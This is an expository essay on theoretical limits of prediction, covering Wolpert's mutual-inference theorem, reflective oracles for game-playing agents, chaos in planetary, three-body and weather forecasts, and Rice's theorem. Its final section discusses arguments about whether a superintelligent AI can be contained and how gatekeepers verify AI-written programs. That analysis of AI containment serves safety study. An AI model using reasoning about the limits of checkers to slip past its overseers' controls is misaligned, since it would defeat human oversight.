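Suppose Ann and Bob each own a machine that answers yes-or-no questions. Ann asks hers, "Will Bob's machine answer yes?" Bob asks his, "Will Ann's machine answer no?" Ann's machine is right exactly when the two answers match, and Bob's is right exactly when they differ, so exactly one machine is wrong, however much computing power they have.

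Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved this as a theorem about any two devices in the same universe. He describes a device by its setup, which includes the question, and its yes-or-no conclusion. A device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?" in every history that the laws of physics allow. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. The proof follows the story of Ann and Bob. Each machine must have a setup for the "yes" question and one for the "no" question, and the owners are free to choose the pair that clashes.

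Wolpert's theorem assumes very little about physics. It holds even in a finite, deterministic universe without chaos, and it applies to oracles. Because the definitions don't mention time, it also covers devices that observe the present or recall the past. A device can't even infer its own conclusion, since it would have to correctly answer "Will you answer no?" Wolpert adds that every device fails on some quantity. If a machine in a deterministic universe has to state at noon whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state that follows from the machine's having answered "no", it will be wrong, even if its owner has programmed it with the correct answer.

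The definition of inference is strict because it requires a guarantee for every question about the quantity. Failing to meet it may matter little in practice, and Wolpert notes that for any single quantity there is a possible device that infers it. The theorem also allows one of two devices to infer the other. Independence matters too, because if Ann's choice of question restricts Bob's, the clashing pair of questions may never come up. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) extended the theory to devices that sometimes err. Its result about the product of two devices' error probabilities resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in form.

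### Foreseeing one's own decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the halting problem to people making decisions. He assumes that a decider is a physical system and that a Turing machine, perhaps with a source of random bits, can simulate the laws that govern it. The halting problem then implies that no program can always predict whether a decider will reach a decision, or which one.

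Since real deciders face deadlines, Lloyd adds a version with a time limit, in which no answer by the deadline counts as "no". A program can then always find the decision by simulating the decider until the deadline. But if a general forecasting program always finished a few steps before the deadline, somebody could build a decider that runs the forecast of its own decision and does the opposite, still in time, which would make the forecast wrong. So for some decisions, any general forecasting method must take longer than the decider does. Lloyd applies this to a decider that forecasts itself and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than deciding.

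Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics fixes their choices, since they cannot know the outcome until they have thought it through. He also writes that predicting other people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The theorem doesn't support this claim about averages, because it concerns only the hardest cases for a fully general method. It also doesn't limit how many seconds a prediction takes. As Lloyd acknowledges, a fast computer that simulates a slow brain step by step can finish before the brain does.

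*Free agency and determinism* (2021) calls Lloyd's picture of agents as Turing machines an idealization, and an oracle would upset that picture. A halting oracle can settle any such agent's decision in two queries, by asking whether a simulation of the agent ever reaches "yes" and whether it ever reaches "no", however long the agent deliberates. Lloyd's conclusion would then no longer hold for ordinary people, but it would still hold for the oracle's owner, because a Turing machine cannot simulate a decision that depends on consulting the oracle.

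### Forecasts that still work

Statistical forecasts are still possible. Lloyd notes that any program for predicting decisions must sometimes fail, but better programs can fail less often. Published forecasts about crowds can be right even when people react against them. Suppose a traffic service announces that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, and some drivers avoid the crowd, so the share that takes it is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the service announces 53%, about 53% of drivers take the bridge. Wolpert rejects the general claim that no prediction can account for how learning it will affect the agent, and points out that engineers routinely design control systems that do so.

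An oracle owner could also forecast weaker systems. A thermostat, Lloyd's example of a decider with no capacity to model itself, is fully predictable. A civilization with a halting oracle could foresee anything an ordinary computer would do from a known starting state, and one with a second-level oracle could foresee what the first civilization's programs would do.

A forecast can be right if the agent never sees it. Lloyd recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would. But keeping a forecast secret may not be enough if the agent is as capable as the forecaster. An agent with the same oracle, data and forecasting program can work out the forecast itself and do the opposite, so the program must either give a wrong answer or never finish.

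## How equally powerful agents could predict one another

An agent that can compute a forecast of its own action can defy it if the forecast names a single action. Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to defy. Game theorists met the same difficulty when they asked how players of a repeated game could learn to predict each other, and their version has a solution.

### The grain of truth problem

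In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a probability for each strategy the others might use, update these probabilities as they watch the others play, and always do what is best according to their current beliefs. They proved that such players learn to predict each other if each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, for the strategies the others really use. Their play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

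This condition is hard to meet because the best strategy against a range of opponents is usually more complicated than any of them, and so falls outside the range. An opponent who reasons the same way will then use a strategy that the first player thought impossible.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. Neither knows the other's t, which may be infinite. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the values of t, the best response is another strategy of this kind,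 so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategies doesn't help. If Ann adds Bob's strategy to the ones she considers, her beliefs change, and her best strategy may change too. Bob then has to add her new strategy, which may change his, and so on. Considering every possible strategy also fails, because there are too many for each to have a positive probability. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. AIXI's hypotheses don't meet this requirement because they don't include AIXI itself.

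### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such a set in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle answers questions about randomized programs, which may flip coins and may query the same oracle. A query names a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and in effect asks, "Does T, given x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" An oracle O is *reflective* if it follows two rules for every query, where T runs with O itself as its oracle:

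- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers "yes".
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers "no".

In all other cases O may give either answer, or answer at random with a fixed probability of "yes".

If T always finishes, O has this freedom only when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. If T may run forever, O can have more freedom. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. O must answer "yes" when p is below 0.3 and "no" when p is above 0.5, but it is free in between. The original definition is stricter and requires a single cutoff q, which in this example can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. O must answer "yes" below q and "no" above it, and can answer randomly only at q itself. The oracle then treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. An agent can close in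 on q without running T by halving the range with each query.

Because the oracle may answer at random, a contrarian program does not cause a paradox. Let C be a program that asks the oracle, "Does C output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability a, then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. Then a would be 1 and C would never output 1, which is a contradiction.

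2. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. Then a would be 0 and C would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.

3. So 1 − a is exactly 1/2, and a is 1/2 too. The rules allow a random answer in this case, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. If C used a threshold of 0.7 instead, it would have to output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" 30% of the time. The oracle is right about the probabilities even for a program designed to contradict it, but it doesn't reveal what the program will do on a particular run.

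### Why such oracles exist

A table can list the probability of a "yes" for every query. Such a table determines how programs would behave if it supplied their answers, and that behavior determines which answers the two rules require. The required answers form a revised table, or a range of revised tables where the rules leave a choice. A reflective oracle is a table that is one of its own revisions.

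For the program C, only the entry a matters. The revised entry is 1 if a is below 1/2, 0 if a is above 1/2, and can be any value from 0 to 1 if a is exactly 1/2. On a graph, the revised entry runs along the top, drops vertically at a = 1/2, and continues along the bottom. The diagonal, where the entry equals its revision, must cross this path, and does so at 1/2. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

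Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to tables with many entries, and a 1952 version by Ky Fan covers tables with infinitely many. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of each table to form an unbroken range, and the freedom at the threshold ensures that they do. The full proof also gives each program an entry for its output probability and updates that entry one step of the program at a time, so the proof also covers programs that never finish.

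That proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm that converges to one. It lists all queries and, at stage k, looks for a table of answers to the first k, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), that breaks neither rule when each program runs for at most k steps. It then tries to extend this table to stage k + 1. If no extension works, it returns to an earlier stage and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm revises its choice at each stage only finitely often and settles on a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

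### How a reflective oracle differs from a halting oracle

A halting oracle must identify programs that run forever, whereas a reflective oracle may treat such a program as if it had finished with some output. Leike and colleagues proved that no single method can use every reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. Such a method would work with their limit-computable oracle, so a contrarian program could use the halting answers to calculate the oracle's answer about itself, instead of asking for it, and always do the opposite. This is a contradiction, because the oracle must answer correctly about a program whose output is certain.

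Some reflective oracles contain the answers to the halting problem, because an oracle's free choices about programs that never finish can store any information. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that for this reason some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. They leave open whether any probability distribution is computable with every reflective oracle but not by an ordinary program.

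The owner of a halting oracle could build the limit-computable one, since a halting oracle can compute anything limit-computable. For each query, the owner would calculate the probability of a "yes" as precisely as necessary and then answer "yes" with that probability. With this device, agents less powerful than the owner could predict one another.

Agents who all own halting oracles would need a reflective oracle that also covers programs that query a halting oracle. Such a reflective oracle exists. The existence theorem in *Reflective Oracles* allows the answers to some queries to be fixed in advance, for instance to store the halting answers, while the oracle stays reflective on the rest. But a halting oracle alone can't compute this reflective oracle. If it could, a program with a halting oracle could compute the forecast of its own output and do the opposite. A second-level oracle, which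 solves the halting problem for programs with halting oracles, should be enough, since the same search works one level up.

### Agents with a shared oracle

Leike and colleagues give every agent the same reflective oracle. Each agent's hypotheses are all the worlds that a randomized program with this oracle can generate. The agent weighs these hypotheses and chooses its actions as AIXI does. Unlike with AIXI, a program with the oracle can compute both the weighted mixture and the best action, so each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

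The method of choosing an action also avoids AIXI's problem with ties. Suppose actions a and b are worth V(a) and V(b), both between 0 and 1. The agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(a) − V(b))/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent chooses a. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give any answer, which does no harm because the actions are equally good. The agent never has to find out whether there is a tie, whereas AIXI needed a second-level oracle to do so.

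In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor applied reflective oracles to Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) revisits the predictor.

### What the agents end up playing

The equilibrium theorems depend on what the agents know. An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy.

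| What the agents know at the start | How they choose | Result, for any ε above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response to the others | Strategies that are all best responses to each other exist, and the oracle is enough to compute them |
| A repeated game, but not each other's strategies | Best action according to their beliefs | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
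| Neither the game nor the strategies | Best action according to their beliefs | No guarantee |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | The probability that each agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1 |

Leike and colleagues thought the repeated-game result followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, provided that the agents also know that the others reason as they do. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved this quite correctly. They supply a proof and show that the agents don't need that extra knowledge. According to Cole Wyeth's announcement, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, the rest of the work mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper left implicit. The new paper also extends the theory to games with more than two actions and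 to players with different sets of actions.

The game of matching pennies shows why there is no guarantee in the third row. Two players each show one side of a coin. One, the matcher, wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth and colleagues compare the game to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to deduce which cup Westley has poisoned from what Westley would expect him to think. Suppose that neither player knows the game, and that each has a dogmatic prior that ties it to a fixed habit. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, but would win every round by always showing heads. The other player could also win every round by showing the opposite of the matcher's predictable sequence, but neither player ever tries its better strategy.

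Thompson sampling fixes this by making the agents explore. The result in the last row holds for every computable game, the strategies are limit-computable, and the agents need not know in advance that other agents exist. But the theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes. The agents also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made before.

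These results are compatible with earlier theorems that seemed to rule them out. John Nachbar showed that, in games such as matching pennies, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties: players can learn to predict each other, they always have a near-best response in the set, simple changes such as renaming the actions never produce a strategy outside the set, and every randomized strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomized one takes fairly often. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle lack the last property, because some of them randomize in ways that no deterministic member of the set can imitate.

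Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and a tiny random change to the payoffs almost always makes them unequal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games excludes arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's free choices about programs that never finish can make the two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection but suggests that small errors in a real device could matter a great deal.

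### Predicting oneself along with the others

Wyeth and colleagues also apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It chooses its next action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its model of itself predicts, instead of planning ahead. The theory requires the agent's actual behaviour to be among the possibilities the model includes, and a reflective oracle makes this possible.

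*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by having agents predict their own actions and the rest of the world with a single model. They do this using a new device called a *reflective universal inductor*. Let ρ be a mixture of all programs that may query the device, with more weight on shorter programs. A program can query whether ρ gives a particular next bit, after a particular history, a probability greater than p. The device must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. The paper proves that such a device exists for every suitable choice of weights, and that ρ's predictions converge to the truth in any world that such a program generates.

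The inductor leaves out the probability that a program never finishes, which a reflective oracle would assign arbitrarily to one output or another. This keeps it closer to Solomonoff's method, but all agents must use the same weights, and a program must fix a limit on its number of queries before producing each bit of output. The agents can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while agents with a reflective oracle can plan for an infinite future.

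### Which oracle, and which equilibrium

There are many reflective oracles, and agents with different ones may fail to predict each other. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each car's program asks the oracle, "Will the other car keep right with probability greater than 1/2?" and keeps right if the answer is "yes" and left otherwise. A reflective oracle can answer these queries in exactly three ways: always "yes", always "no", or "yes" half the time for each car. The cars pass safely in the first two cases and crash half the time in the third. All three are Nash equilibria, and the oracle's probabilities are correct in each. But if one car uses an oracle that always answers "yes" and the other uses one that always answers "no", they crash every time, although each oracle's answer implied that they would pass safely.

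*Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that reflective oracles show the problem can be solved, but objects that every result about several agents assumes that the agents share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

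A civilization with halting oracles could meet the requirement by agreeing on a program. If the program fixes the order of the queries and the rule for choosing between possible tables, the search algorithm always produces the same oracle, so everyone who runs it gets the same probabilities. Two civilizations that had never communicated would have to choose the same program by chance, and rivals might not want to be predictable.

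Even with a shared oracle, agents can predict each other perfectly and still do badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a player who is nearly sure that the other will defect in round 100 does best to defect just before then. Two players with such beliefs soon defect forever, and each predicts the other correctly.

Agents that also predict themselves may do better. If two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma once, the usual theory is that each should defect, because its choice has no effect on the other's. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so each copy expects its cooperation to be matched, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since neither choice causes the other. The paper also gives more weight to worlds with similar agents, because a program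 that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two different ones.

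## Predicting the physical world: computation against measurement

A shared oracle would help agents predict one another, but a civilization also wants to predict many things that are not agents, such as the weather and the paths of planets. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to this intellect, which later writers named Laplace's demon.

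Laplace's demon needs the exact laws of nature, the exact state of the world at one time, and enough computation to work out what follows. A halting oracle would supply the computation. It would also help its owner infer laws and states from data, as AIXI does. But it couldn't make measurements, and in many systems a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast.

### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecast therefore stays useful for a time

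T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate of growth, λ ("lambda"), is the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Halving the measurement error δ extends the forecast by (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.7 Lyapunov times, however small δ already was. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 6.9 Lyapunov times, and a million times more precisely adds only 13.8. The formula has no term for computing power because it applies to a forecaster who calculates perfectly.

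### The planets

In 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the solar system is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed this in 1992 with a fuller calculation, according to *Surfing on the Edge* (2007). At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow 10 billion times, to the distance between the Earth and the Sun, in 5 × ln(10^10), or about 115, million years. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) gives a rounder figure of 100 million years, with the error growing tenfold every 10 million years.

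A mature civilization could measure far more precisely. Suppose it could measure positions to within the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, where physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. This would make the starting error about 10^36 times smaller, but would extend the forecast by only about 415 million years. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) estimates that forecasting the Earth's position to within 150 metres, 500 million years ahead, would need a starting error of about 10^(−42) metres, some ten million times smaller than the Planck length.

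Such differences can determine whether a planet's orbit stays stable. Laskar simulated several copies of the solar system in which the Earth's position differed by 150 metres, picked the copy with the most extreme orbit after 500 million years, and repeated the process from that copy. In a later experiment with shifts of 15 metres, Mercury's orbit became unstable after 13 rounds, covering 3.5 billion years. No foreseeable measurement could rule out such an outcome, though a forecaster could estimate how likely it is.

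Measurement error can even make it unclear whether a system is chaotic. *Is the outer Solar System chaotic?* simulated the outer planets' orbits from many starting positions, all within observational error. Some paths were regular, and others were chaotic, with Lyapunov times from 11 million to 230 million years. An oracle could calculate every path exactly, but only better observations could show which one the planets are on.

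### Three black holes

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, looked for systems that even Planck-length precision would not make predictable. They simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another, until one escapes and the other two remain as a pair. Newton's laws also work backwards in time, so the researchers ran each simulation to the end and then back for the same time. If the masses did not return to their starting positions, errors in the calculation had grown so much that the computed path no longer belonged to the original system.

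They tested 1,212 starting positions. At ordinary computer precision, about half the simulations failed. The share that fails, f, depends on the numerical accuracy ε ("epsilon") roughly as

log₁₀ f = 0.029 · log₁₀ ε + 0.15

so ten more decimal places only halve it. Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes, each with the mass of a million Suns, about one parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths, and setting ε to 10^(−51) gives f ≈ 5%. They concluded that up to 5% of such triples are fundamentally unpredictable.

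This figure applies only to triples with no overall rotation, and it uses numerical error as a stand-in for physical disturbance. The word "fundamentally" is also justified only if positions have no exact values below the Planck length. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) argues for this, citing string theory and other approaches to quantum gravity, but no experiment has confirmed it.

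Many triples are much less sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared starting positions that differed by 1/320 of a Planck length and still found both chaotic and regular regions. In a regular region, a tiny disturbance doesn't change the outcome. Statistical forecasts remain possible even in the chaotic regions. When Boekholt and colleagues compared calculations at accuracies of 10^(−6) and 10^(−70), individual triples often had very different lifetimes, but the overall distribution of lifetimes looked the same.

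### The weather

Each halving of the initial error extends a forecast of the planets' motion by the same amount of time, but it may extend a weather forecast by less and less. In 1969, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside them faster still. These small errors then spread to larger scales.

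Suppose a weather model divides the air into 10-kilometre cells and, given perfect observations, can forecast seven days ahead. With cells half as wide, the model includes smaller motions, but their errors grow twice as fast, so the gain is only three and a half days. The next halving gains only half of that, or one and three-quarter days, and so on. Even with infinitely small cells, the forecast would last

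7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days.

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. Palmer connects the question to the unsolved problem of whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions. In real air, friction smooths out motion below roughly a millimetre, so at that scale each halving should again add a fixed amount of time, but probably no more than about a second.

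Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. According to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), it becomes the main obstacle only when the starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. A civilization with much better instruments than ours would reach it, and further improvements would then help very little.

### A test with hindsight

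Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google neural network trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast forward from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with what happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this over longer and longer periods, up to 14 days, or 32 days for 61 of the cases. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such records.

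At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and every case improved by at least 77%. In the 61 longer cases, the forecasts were useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and still measurably better than the originals at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on the later weather. Voosen (2025) noted in *30-day forecast?*, a news report for *Science*, that the method had been tried only on historical data and that experts urged caution. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two starting states that look the same on the first day lead to visibly different weather weeks later, so the later record shows which was closer to the truth.

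The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Later work has added to these doubts. Selz and Craig ran six AI weather models, including GraphCast, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models the errors grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones remove noise added to their inputs.

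Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the slow growth of tiny errors in AI weather models to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and fast in the one-hour version, which gave them for only 2.0 days. They argue that a coarse model learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting their rapid error growth. This would explain why such models forecast so well, but it also means that a model's simulated weather may be predictable further ahead than the real atmosphere is.

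In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself rather than the starting state, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as adjusting the starting state (79%). A separate adjustment for each forecast day reduced it by 87%. They could not separate genuine correction from overfitting, and wrote that this casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result. The experiments with physics-based models that they surveyed in 2025 still seem the better guide, and put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

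Some features of the weather stay predictable for longer. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly varying ones. The model roughly matched the leading European physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

### What an oracle would add

A halting oracle would make simulation exact and fast. An ordinary computer can follow three masses or a storm to any precision, but may take far too long. The three-body simulations by Boekholt and colleagues took seven hours on average and up to a month. Someone with a halting oracle could find the lifetime of a three-body system to 50 digits with about 170 queries.

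The oracle's owner could also ask about air divided into one-millimetre cells. The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10^27 of them. The oracle could answer for a hypothetical atmosphere, but to forecast the real weather, the owner would have to measure the air in every cell and include the results in the query.

The owner could also draw the best possible conclusions from its data, which would help most when the data are messy. But the data contain limited information. Combining a million independent measurements of the Earth's position in the best way reduces the error about a thousandfold, which adds 35 million years to the forecast. An ordinary computer can calculate that average. Long records don't remove the problem either, because they determine a past state more precisely than the present one, as later data did in Vonich and Hakim's study.

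An oracle would be uniquely powerful for questions about the endless future of an exactly specified system. "Will these three masses ever separate?" is a Σ1 question if a program can recognise the separation when it happens, so one query settles it. "Will they stay within some fixed distance of each other forever?" is Σ2 and may need a second-level oracle. Both answers concern idealised masses with exactly known starting positions, and real black holes with slightly different positions might behave differently.

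### Quantum randomness

In standard quantum mechanics, the exact state of the world determines only the probabilities of different futures, not a single future as Laplace assumed. An oracle could calculate to any desired precision the probability that a uranium atom decays within the next year, but not whether it will.

Quantum mechanics also limits the planetary forecast before the Planck length does. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is known, the less precisely its velocity can be known. For an object of mass m and Lyapunov time τ, the best trade-off between the two leaves a position error of very roughly √(ħτ/m), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For the Earth this is about 5 × 10^(−23) metres. Perfect instruments would therefore add about 270 million years to the 115-million-year forecast, rather than 415 million. The estimate is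 crude, but the forecast's length depends on the logarithm of the position error, so even a thousandfold mistake in that error would change the result by only 35 million years.

### Forecasting societies

Nobody knows laws for calculating an election result from the state of a billion brains, and nobody could record that state. Even a storm that delays a couple's journey home may change which child they conceive, so a forecaster who can't predict the weather beyond a few weeks can't say who will be alive a century later. Totals are much easier to predict. A statistical office can forecast next year's births quite closely without knowing any of the parents.

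An oracle's owner could search for the shortest model that fits all recorded history and calculate its predictions. These would probably be better than the forecasts of humans who had the same records, but nobody knows how much predictable structure those records contain. People may also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast, and a rival with its own oracle may be able to defy it.

### Which limit matters where

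| Forecast | Main limit | What a halting oracle would add |
|---|---|---|
| An eclipse in 100 years | None that matters | Almost nothing |
| How a new molecule will react | Computation | Nearly everything |
| The Earth's position in 500 million years | Measurement | Exact odds, given the data |
| Rain on a particular day two months ahead | Measurement, probably at any achievable precision | Exact odds, given the data |
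| The decay of one atom | Chance | An exact probability |
| An election in 50 years | Missing laws and data, and people's reactions | Better odds, by an unknown margin |
| Whether a program ever stops | Computation, at any speed | The answer |

Computation is the main limit on prediction where the starting state is easy to know. Water molecules are all alike, so a chemist doesn't need to measure each one, and quantum mechanics describes them very accurately. Digital machines are designed so that small physical disturbances don't change their bits, and their owners can copy a program's full starting state exactly.

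## Checking whether programs are safe

A program's text and starting state determine everything it will do, so an oracle should be better suited to checking software than to forecasting the weather. Ordinary computers can already check whether many programs will ever take a particular action, such as opening a valve. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method an ordinary computer can run works for all programs.

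### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. One such property is printing 7 for at least one input.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. If a checker could tell whether a program prints 7 for at least one input, it could also be used to find out whether any program M halts. Somebody would write a new program that runs M silently and prints 7 if M stops. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so the checker's answer would show whether M halts. For other properties, the new program runs M and then imitates a program that has the property. If a program that never prints anything has the property,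 the same argument works for the opposite property.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states. Rules about the text can also guarantee behaviour. If only one instruction can open a valve, a program without that instruction will never open it.

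### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied similar reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Such an AI can run any program on any input, as a universal Turing machine can.

2. Its programming language includes at least one act that harms people and takes a finite time.

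3. To contain the AI, people need a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm anyone. They can then block the harmful programs and allow the rest.

4. For any program T and input I, somebody can write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then commits the harmful act. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I.

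5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it isn't specific to AI and applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a guarantee of safety and feel safe enough to continue. They doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence, and they expect any practical checker to have some error rate, however small.

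The paper's title claims much more than its theorem establishes. The theorem shows that no single checker can work for all programs and inputs, but people only need to know whether the AI they have built could do harm. An AI that will carry out any program it receives obviously could, because somebody could send it a harmful one. A safer design could run any calculation internally but have no means of performing the harmful act. The theorem doesn't rule out this design or a proof that it works.

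*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. No algorithm can predict what a computer that can run any program will do on every input, but its owner can still be certain it will never do something it has no means of doing.

### Checking fewer programs, or finite ones

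A gatekeeper can refuse every program that it cannot verify. For example, eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, has a verifier that admits only programs it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that approves programs written by an AI assistant. This gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, not a verdict on every program.

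A gatekeeper whose rules never approve an unsafe program will also refuse some safe ones. Suppose somebody submits a program that works like this: "Search for an approval of this program under the rules. If there is one, open the vault. Otherwise do nothing." The rules cannot approve this program, because it would then open the vault. The program therefore never opens the vault, so it is safe even though the gatekeeper refuses it. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

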